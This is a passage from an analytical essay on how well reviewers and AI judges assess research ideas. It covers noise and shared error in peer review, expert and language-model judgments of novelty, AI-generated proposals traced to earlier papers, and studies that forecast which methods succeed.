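A noisy judge will often pick a different idea. If what the judges share is true quality, the expected quality of the top-scoring idea is

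√*r* × (the expected maximum)

This is because an idea that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only √*r* standard deviations above average in quality. The table uses 0.29 as the reliability of a single reviewer.

| Judge | Reliability | Quality of the pick from 10 | Quality of the pick from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.74 |
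| Committee of three | 0.55 | 1.14 | 2.40 |
| Ten reviewers | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 |

One reviewer choosing from 1,000 ideas picks a better idea, on average, than a perfect judge choosing from 10. The reviewer's pick is better than about 96% of ideas, even though two such reviewers would agree on which idea is better in only 59% of pairs. A larger pool can make up for poor judgment, at least when the extra ideas are as good on average as the first ten.

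The chosen idea will still be worse than its score suggests. If we put scores on the same scale as quality, the winning idea out of 1,000 would have a score of about 6.0 and a true quality of 1.74. Choosing the highest score favors ideas that the judge overrated as well as good ideas, and the winner tends to be more overrated when there are more ideas to choose from. Assuming a normal distribution is also generous. If very large errors are more common than very good ideas, the highest scores will mostly go to ideas that the judge has greatly overrated.

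### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers share only true insight into quality. If half of the variance they have in common is instead shared error, such as a dislike of unfashionable subjects, the expected quality of one reviewer's pick from 1,000 ideas falls from 1.74 to 1.23. Adding reviewers helps, but even an unlimited number would only reach 2.29, which is below what three reviewers achieve when they share no errors.

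We can express the loss as a number of judges. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two judges' errors, meaning the gaps between their scores and true quality. If each judge's error has variance *V*, the average of *k* judges has error variance *V*(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*. Independent judges would have *V* / *n*, so *k* judges with correlated errors are worth

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Eight judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. A hundred of them are worth 3.3, which is also the most that any number can reach, because *n* never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Correlations of this size are a practical concern for panels of AI reviewers, which may all make similar mistakes.

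Making judges more consistent can therefore make their average worse. Liu and colleagues used a language model to simulate reviewers and compared their scores for 30 ICLR papers with and without a checklist. They measured error as distance from the average score of all the simulated reviewers without the checklist. The checklist cut the variance of a single reviewer's score from 0.84 to 0.18 but also introduced errors shared by all the reviewers that used it, with a mean square of 0.16.

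With one reviewer, total squared error was much lower with the checklist (0.34) than without it (0.84). With five reviewers, noise fell to 0.04 with the checklist and 0.17 without it, but the checklist group's other 0.16 of error remained, so the unaided group had slightly less error overall. The comparison cannot show which group was closer to the papers' true quality, because the standard was itself an average of simulated opinions. The simulated reviewers also did not tend to disagree about the same papers as human reviewers did.

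### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

Reviewers in three imaginary fields agree equally often. In the first field, everything their judgments have in common is insight. In the second, half of it is shared error, and in the third, all of it is shared error.

| | No shared error | Half shared error | All shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to quality | 29% | 14.5% | 0% |
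| Share due to shared error | 0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Share due to noise | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between two committees of three | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of a committee's average with quality | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0 |

Someone with only the scores could not tell these fields apart. From the scores, we can calculate the total variance and the part that reviewers have in common, and so work out the noise. But the common part includes both quality and shared error, and we cannot separate them using the scores. Adding more papers or more reviewers of the same kind would only let us measure the common part more precisely.

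Researchers who estimate reviewers' accuracy from scores have to assume that reviewers don't share errors. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), for instance, uses the spread of ICLR scores to estimate how far a single reviewer's score lies from a paper's true quality, assuming that reviewers' errors are independent given that quality. If reviewers do share errors, the spread measures how far scores lie from the reviewers' common opinion, and a paper that they all underrate in the same way looks accurately judged.

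A second group of judges can expose an error common to the first group if the second group does not make the same error. The two committees at NeurIPS could reveal errors that members of one committee had picked up from each other, but not errors that both committees brought from their training in the same field. Detecting those requires judges with a different background or evidence other than opinion, such as an experimental result.

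Low agreement limits how accurate scores can be. If noise is independent of quality, the correlation between scores and quality cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. For the 2014 reviewers, that limit is about 0.54 for one reviewer and 0.74 for a committee of three. Any errors the reviewers share would make the true correlations lower than these limits.

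## Can experts tell whether an idea is new?

Novelty seems to be the easiest part of a research judgment to check against something other than opinion. An earlier paper that contains the idea proves that it is old, whatever the reviewers thought, but no single document can prove that an idea is new.

### Refuting and confirming novelty

A reviewer can show that an idea is old by producing an earlier paper that contains it, and anyone with enough background can compare the two. To prove that an idea is new, the reviewer would have to check everything ever written, including work in other fields that uses different words. In practice, a reviewer who calls an idea new means that they haven't found it in earlier work, and they may have searched only their memory.

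When a reviewer searches for an idea and finds no earlier paper, that is evidence the idea is new, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose 40 out of 100 ideas already appear in earlier papers, and a reviewer finds the earlier paper for half of these. The reviewer passes the other 80 ideas as new, and 20 of them (25%) are old. A reviewer who finds 80% of the earlier papers passes 68 ideas, of which 8 (12%) are old. Reviewers rarely learn what share of earlier papers they miss, because an old idea whose source they missed looks just like a new one.

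Reviewers who have read the same papers tend to miss the same sources, so they may all be wrong when they agree that an idea is new. Averaging reviewers' scores is therefore a poor way to judge novelty. If two reviewers give an idea 8 out of 10 for novelty and a third gives it 2 and names an earlier paper that contains it, the right score is close to 2, not the average of 6.

Showing that an idea isn't new still takes some judgment. Two papers rarely describe exactly the same thing, so someone has to decide how much overlap with earlier work is enough to rule out novelty.

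### The 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing write research proposals and 79 review them (24 people did both). Most were PhD students, and every reviewer had published at least two papers. Each writer picked one of seven topics on prompting language models and received $300 for a proposal written within ten days. The five best proposals each earned a $1,000 bonus. For each human proposal, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. The system first generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and later ranked its proposals by comparing them in pairs. Si also selected another set of AI proposals by hand, in case the system's ranking missed the best ones.

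Writing style could have revealed which proposals came from AI or made them look more polished, so all the proposals followed the same template and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. Si checked that the human proposals kept their original content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right only half the time.

Each proposal then received two to four blind reviews, with these average scores out of 10:

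| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The gap in novelty, unlike the gap in feasibility, was statistically significant whether the analysis treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit. The human proposals were probably not their writers' best work, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The advantage of the AI ideas also did not last. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the human ideas did better on many measures.

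These scores measure how new the ideas seemed to reviewers, who spent about half an hour on each review. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not novel. The other 218 contained no such link, so their novelty scores depended largely on what the reviewer already knew or could quickly find.

### How closely do reviewers agree on novelty?

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the novelty scores for 98 of these ideas. Two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same score 19.6% of the time and scores within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by 1.8 points on average.

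Half of the pairs were within a point, but chance alone would have produced nearly as many because most scores were near the middle of the scale. If reviewers had drawn their scores at random from a bell curve with the same spread, about 15% of pairs would have matched exactly and 44% would have been within a point. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was between 0.24 and 0.26. This means that the squared difference between two scores for the same idea was, on average, only about a quarter smaller than between any two scores in the study.

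Scores this noisy can still reveal a difference between two large groups of ideas, since each average in the table comes from more than 100 reviews. They are much less useful for judging individual ideas. Given the spread of the scores, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea only about 62% of the time. The averages could also be biased, for instance if AI proposals tended to describe old ideas in unfamiliar terms and this led many reviewers to overrate their novelty.

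Reviewers also disagreed about the ideas' general merit. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then tested whether the other half would sort those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers on language models. Agreement was probably higher for the conferences because their reviewers could see experimental results.

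Reviewers may find it easier to pick the more novel of two ideas than to score each one. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had people compare two AI methods' solutions to research problems. The judges preferred one method's solutions 78% of the time and agreed with each other moderately well (kappa 0.445). However, that method was designed to borrow solutions from distant fields, so the more novel solution may have been obvious in many pairs.

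### What happens when experts look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that a set of 50 AI-written research documents was plagiarised and to search for the sources. The set consisted of 36 new proposals written with Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from another automated system, The AI Scientist.

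The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method was a mix of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the suspected sources' authors to ask whether they agreed. By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were confirmed as plagiarism. Including another six, whose source authors they could not reach, would bring the share to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

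"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal from the 2024 study, is one of the confirmed copies and shows how an ordinary review can miss a source. It estimates the uncertainty of a language model's answer by having the model answer a question several times, recording in a graph how well the answers support one another, and computing a confidence score from the graph's shape. Three of the study's reviewers each gave the proposal 6 for novelty ("reasonably novel" on the review form). One wrote that they had looked for earlier work with exactly the same idea and found none. Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced the proposal to a 2023 paper whose method corresponded step by step. The proposal's "resonance graph", for example, was called a "weighted adjacency matrix" in the paper. The paper's authors agreed that the methods matched.

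Ordinary reviewers read AI and human proposals in random order, had no reason to suspect copying, and also had to assess feasibility, effectiveness and excitement. The experts in the directed search only had to look for copying, and they worked on topics they had named as their specialities. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the instruction to be suspicious and how much from better knowledge of the topic or more time.

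The experts' suspicion also produced false alarms. The verified scores imply that source authors commented on 18 documents that the experts had rated 4 or 5, and that their responses moved six of these below 4. So the experts and source authors disagreed about whether an idea was old in a third of these cases, even with both documents available. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

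A more serious gap is that nobody searched for earlier versions of the human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent old ideas, and Si and colleagues had to discard one human submission because it essentially paraphrased the abstract of an existing paper. The 24% therefore shows that novelty scores from ordinary reviews can be badly wrong, but not that the human ideas were newer. It is also not a good estimate for current AI systems, since the new proposals came from a 2024 model.

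### Comparing is easier than finding

Gupta and Pruthi also tested the two halves of the task separately. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals, then asked two language models to detect the copying under three conditions.

| Copies detected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| With the source paper supplied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| With a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
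| From memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the original next to it, but did much worse when they had to find the original themselves. GPT-4o had an advantage when working from memory, probably because it had written the copies. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar detected none of the 36 copies they were tested on. Because all the proposals in this test were copies, it does not show how often the models would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

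The search engine condition is close to the filter that Si and colleagues' system applied to its own proposals. That filter discarded only about 1% of them, and all the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi's experts rated as direct copies had passed it.

A search for earlier work can miss an idea that goes by a different name. Liu, Shen and colleagues built a system that rates an idea's novelty by its distance from the closest papers it can find. The system gave 9.79 out of 10 to a proposal for combining conflicting evidence through "probabilistic opinion pooling", while human reviewers gave it an average of 5.67. The technique is well established in statistics as "linear opinion pooling", but the system did not match the two terms and rated the proposal as highly novel because it found no close matches.

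Judging novelty against a fixed set of papers removes the need to search the literature. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's novelty ratings with the average ratings of three PhD students. The correlation was 0.68 for novelty relative to eight supplied papers and 0.50 for novelty relative to the wider literature. A higher correlation for the supplied papers is expected, but with only 20 ideas the difference could easily be due to chance.

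### How stable are AI judgments of novelty?

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to judge how novel the ideas are. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much these judgments depend on how the question is asked.

The benchmark uses only ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers agreed about their novelty. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none questioned it, and if it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the low-novelty group met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones, about 1.5% of all submissions. Like Baig and colleagues' test of research taste, the benchmark excludes papers that experts disagree about, and its labels still contain the errors that experts share. Because it also selects on overall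 ratings, a judge could score well by recognising good papers without assessing their novelty.

Even on these clear cases, six language models scored only 61 to 81 out of 100 when asked whether single ideas were novel.

The researchers also paired each novel paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt without access to the literature. In one prompt, they told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. Switching from the first prompt to the second changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the judge was unstable even if some of the labels are wrong. No wording was best for every model,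 since changes that helped one judge often hurt another.

Giving the judges related papers to read improved some of them by at most 16 points and made little difference to others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which reading related work turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found errors in both directions. In one case, the judge was given two papers that each contained half of an idea and wrongly classed the combination as old. In another, the judge had classed an idea as a routine mix of known parts, but reversed its verdict because the five papers it received did not contain that mix. The logic of novelty would lead us to expect the second mistake, in which the judge treated a short search that found no match as confirmation that the idea was new. A newer model with unlimited web searches did no better than the best of the simpler judges and cost about ten times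 as much.

To check their labels, the researchers had a computer science professor compare 30 of the pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. Most were pairs that the strongest AI judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel. This is consistent with the 2024 study, in which reviewers found AI ideas more novel, because that study compared human ideas from ten-day assignments with AI ideas selected from thousands. Here, the human ideas came from some of the best-rated papers at a major conference, and the AI ideas were a single model's first attempt.

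AI judges may also be too easily impressed by AI-written work. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 published computer science papers, and had other models write questions from the same background literature. AI judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel and tended to prefer them to the researchers' own. Human experts preferred the researchers' questions, and found many of the model-written ones too narrow or too close to a single source. The AI judges' preference is somewhat inflated, because the study compared the best-scoring of five model-written questions with one human question. When scores are noisy, the best of five will often win even if all the questions are equally good.

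Disagreement among experts limits how closely any AI judge can match their ratings, but current judges are not at that limit. The system from *Navigating Ideation Space* correlated at 0.37 with the average novelty scores from the 2024 study, and GPT-5.2 at 0.43. Each idea's average came from about 2.3 reviews, which gives it a reliability of about 0.45 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A judge that perfectly captured the experts' common opinion would therefore correlate with these averages at about 0.67. That is well above 0.37, which Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest is close to the practical maximum because experts agree so little with one another.

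### Do reviewers mark down unfamiliar work?

Even if reviewers recognise a new idea, they may hold its novelty against it. A fair test of this needs a measure of novelty that doesn't come from the reviewer, because a reviewer who likes a proposal may call it novel for that reason. In the 2024 scores, reviewers' novelty scores correlated at 0.73 with their overall scores, while feasibility scores had almost no correlation with them (0.10). This is only weak evidence that reviewers favour novelty, since the same person gave both the novelty score and the overall score.

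For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for medical research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

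In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found the reverse for finished papers. They studied more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics, and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. Journals were 6.5 percentage points more likely to accept manuscripts in the most novel fifth than in the least novel fifth. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts, and editors favoured them even among manuscripts with similar reviewer recommendations. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional had an even larger advantage, so the journals seem to have preferred new combinations that were well grounded in familiar work.

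Both findings could be true. Evaluators may mark down a novel proposal because it might fail, whereas a finished paper can show that the idea worked. Researchers may also abandon their least successful novel projects before submitting anything, which would make the novel manuscripts that journals receive look unusually good. The grant study assigned evaluators at random, which rules out harsh evaluators happening to get the novel proposals, but those proposals may still have been weaker in other ways. Both studies measure unusual combinations of keywords or references, which is not quite the same as novelty, since an old idea under a new name can score high on either measure.

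## Can experts tell which research will succeed?

A new idea can still fail, so reviewers also have to judge whether it will succeed. Researchers have tested this judgment in three main ways. They have counted the citations that papers received in the years after review, had people carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored, and asked experts which of two methods would do better in an experiment. The experts mostly did badly, but some of these results are weaker evidence about their judgment than they first seem.

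### Do highly rated papers get more citations?

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence compared the citation counts of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the average rating each paper received from its reviewers. They used the logarithm of each count because a few papers collect a large share of all citations and would otherwise dominate the result.

| Papers | Reviewers' rating | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
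|---|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in the review | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Papers were accepted mainly on their quality scores, but among the accepted papers those scores had no detectable relation to citations. The impact rating correlated slightly better with citations, although the two committees agreed so little about impact that this correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.52.

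The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. That confidence ought to depend mainly on the reviewer's expertise, but the two committees' average confidence in their reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.39, so something about the paper must have affected it too. Cortes and Lawrence suspect it was the paper's clarity. Reviewers feel surer about a well-written paper, and other researchers may find it easier to use and cite.

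Cortes and Lawrence looked for the rejected papers by searching for similar titles by the same contact author. They traced 680 of the 1,264 papers, and 427 of those had appeared at another conference or in a journal. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Because quality scores correlated with citations only among the rejected papers, they concluded that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

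### Why the correlation is lower among accepted papers

The two correlations are not directly comparable because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. The scores vary less, but everything else that affects citations varies as much as before, so the correlation falls even if reviewers judge good papers as accurately as bad ones.

We can estimate how much of the difference it explains. If *r* is the correlation across all submissions, and *u* is the spread of scores within a group divided by the spread across all submissions, the correlation within the group is

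*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the conference accepts the top quarter strictly by score. Then *u* is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers, so restriction of range alone would account for the drop from 0.22 to 0.15. The remaining drop, from 0.15 to 0.05, is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

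The chairs' good judgment may also have lowered the correlation among accepted papers. They accepted some papers with low scores, presumably because they saw merits that the scores missed. If they were often right, those papers would earn more citations than their scores suggest. The correlation for rejected papers is also uncertain, because it leaves out the 584 that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace. If many of those had very low scores and never appeared anywhere, the true correlation is above 0.22.

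Later conferences provide much larger samples. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared review scores with citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19 at ICLR in each year from 2018 to 2023, and between 0.09 and 0.10 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. These correlations are small, but with more than 2,000 NeurIPS papers a year they are clearly above zero. The 95% interval for the 2014 result, about −0.05 to 0.15, includes the later NeurIPS figures. Scores for accepted papers are probably related to citations, but too weakly for a sample of 414 papers to detect.

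### Authors' rankings of their own papers

A study of ICML, another large machine learning conference, also casts doubt on the idea that reviewers are best at spotting weak papers. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality before reviewing began in 2023, then counted citations over 16 months. The table compares each author's highest- and lowest-rated papers, first by review score and then by the author's own ranking.

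| Average citations | Highest review score | Lowest review score | Author's top choice | Author's bottom choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 25.6 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Rejected papers | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |

Both differences by author ranking were statistically significant, but neither difference by review score was. Review scores also separated the rejected papers less than the accepted ones, the opposite of the 2014 pattern.

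On accepted papers, authors' advantage over reviewers depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a 5 out of 10, a lower score than the authors' other submissions received. If each of the 280 authors with several accepted papers contributed one paper to each average, this paper added about 3.5 citations to the average for low-scoring papers. Without it, high-scoring papers would average about 25.6 citations and low-scoring papers 14.2, while papers their authors ranked high would average 23.9 and those they ranked low 13.8. Reviewers would then have done about as well as authors. But missing the most cited paper in the sample is a serious failure if the goal is to find important work.

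Authors did clearly better on rejected papers. They know their work in more detail than a reviewer can from one reading, but they can also make their predictions come true by promoting their favourite paper. The result held after Su and colleagues accounted for how early authors posted a paper online and how often they cited it themselves, but authors can promote a paper in other ways.

### What citations fail to measure

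Reviewers were mostly not trying to predict citations, so a weak correlation between their scores and citations is not strong evidence against them. On the 2014 form, they rated quality separately from impact, and quality was partly defined as technical soundness. By that definition, a flawless proof about a subject that interests 20 people deserves a high score, but it will get few citations.

Citation rates also differ between fields, so a mediocre paper on a popular topic can easily collect more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. A conference like NeurIPS covers both kinds of topic. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between review scores and citations became stronger in some fields and vanished in others.

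In the table, papers accepted at ICML received about twice as many citations as rejected ones, but this is weak evidence that reviewers can tell which research will succeed. Reviewers may have picked the better papers, or publication at ICML may have brought the accepted papers more readers. We would need to accept papers at random to tell these explanations apart.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

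Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the proposals from the 2024 study of human and AI ideas. They asked each researcher for their preferred topics and randomly assigned them a proposal on one of those topics. People had produced 19 of the proposals and AI had produced 24, but the researchers did not know which kind they had. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews.

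| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards, though with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. On the effectiveness scale, a 5 means mixed results compared with existing methods and a 3 means no significant improvement. The average project of either kind therefore did not clearly beat existing methods.

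Part of the AI ideas' fall may be due to which ideas happened to enter the study. Across all the ideas in the 2024 study, AI ideas led human ideas by only about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness, but among the 43 that people carried out, they led by 1.2 points. The sample contained AI ideas with unusually high scores and human ideas with slightly low ones. Some of those scores were probably due to luck, so a second set of reviews would have narrowed the gap even without any experiments. AI ideas fell 1.8 points further than human ones, and this effect could explain at most about 0.8 of those points, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

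### Did the first scores predict the second ones?

The correlation between scores before and after execution measures how well reviewers ranked the ideas within each group. A fall in the average score doesn't show this, because if every AI idea had lost exactly two points, the reviewers would have been too generous but would have ranked those ideas perfectly.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
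|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

None of these correlations is clearly different from zero. The most striking one, −0.32 for excitement about AI ideas, has a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.09, so these results don't establish that reviewers prefer AI ideas that fail.

Surprises in the experiments also don't explain the whole mismatch. Reviewers' scores are noisy, so two sets of reviews of the same unchanged proposal would not match perfectly either. If one reviewer's novelty score has a reliability of 0.25, roughly the level of agreement in the 2024 study, the expected correlation between an average of 2.3 reviews and an average of 4.2 reviews is about 0.5. The novelty correlations are well below that, even though experiments should affect novelty scores least, since running an idea doesn't change what earlier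 papers contain. The second group of reviewers may have judged novelty differently, perhaps because they had a finished paper to compare with earlier work.

A sample of 43 ideas, split into two groups, could easily miss modest foresight. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 ideas. At 103 hours each, that is nearly 9,000 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to review the results.

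### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to find out why their opinions had changed. Before the experiments were run, many reviewers assumed in their scoring that the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but expected a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Such a score mostly reflects how interesting a success would be and leaves out how likely it is.

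After the experiments, nearly all reviewers commented on the results. One reviewer marked down an AI idea for making language models more empathetic because it did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed problems that did not depend on the results, such as missing comparisons with well-known methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing costs. Earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems, though a careful reader could have spotted some of them in the proposal. The experiments seem to have helped partly by supplying facts and partly by making reviewers think about details.

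People also had to change the proposals to make them workable, with an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for people to judge a language model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these, a reviewer of the proposal had thought the planned study with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised it for lacking human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. They allowed changes to experimental details but not to the central method, and reviewers found the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original proposals.

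A more basic limitation of the study is that reviewers supplied both the predictions and the outcomes. Those who scored effectiveness after execution could read the results, so their scores are probably closer to fact than the earlier ones. Scores for excitement and overall merit were still opinions, and both groups of reviewers could have shared the same prejudices. All the ideas also concerned prompting methods, which are quick to test. Experts might be better or worse at judging projects that take years.

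### Which of two methods will score higher?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so predictions about benchmark results can be checked without relying on a reviewer's judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the method that did better on most of them. A forecaster read descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicted the winner.

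The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs in total. Most had published on their assigned topic. The majority opinion of each topic's five experts was correct for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about the same as chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

A majority vote should cancel out much of the noise in individual judgments. If each expert were right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority of five would be right 68% of the time. So these experts either had little ability to predict the winners or made the same mistakes. Experts often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse of the pair, which suggests they shared some mistakes.

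Wen and colleagues also report 60.0% accuracy for the best expert on each topic. This is not evidence of skill, because they chose the best experts using the same pairs on which they measured accuracy. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. Experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

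### Can a trained model do better?

Wen and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and had a second component search for relevant papers. This system chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended. The experts did not take that test, but on the 45 pairs they did judge, the system got 29 right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. The scoring was stricter for the system, which had to give the same answer when the order of the two methods was reversed. Even so, a lead of seven pairs out of 45 is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the system is better than the experts.

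Published pairs may contain clues unrelated to whether an idea is good. A paper usually introduces a new method and reports that it beats older ones, so a model could score well by recognising which method is newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other superficial differences, such as one method being more specialised. For the 289 differences they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the difference pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to have relied partly on such clues.

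Unpublished ideas are a better test. Wen and colleagues took 35 projects from the execution study, none of which had appeared online, and asked the system whether each new method had beaten the existing method it was tested against. Excluding ties, the system was right for 21 of 33 (63.6%). This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark results. Each pair concerned a single benchmark, and they left out pairs with very similar scores. After training on most of the pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly for 77.1% of 869 test pairs. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training,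 scored 61.1%. As in the earlier study, an answer that changed when the pair was shown in the opposite order counted as an error, so random guessing would score 25%.

The small model did much worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, it scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5 and above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop suggests that much of what the model had learned was specific to language processing. Another version scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts, so their study does not show whether people would have found these pairs equally hard.

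### Predicting the size of an effect

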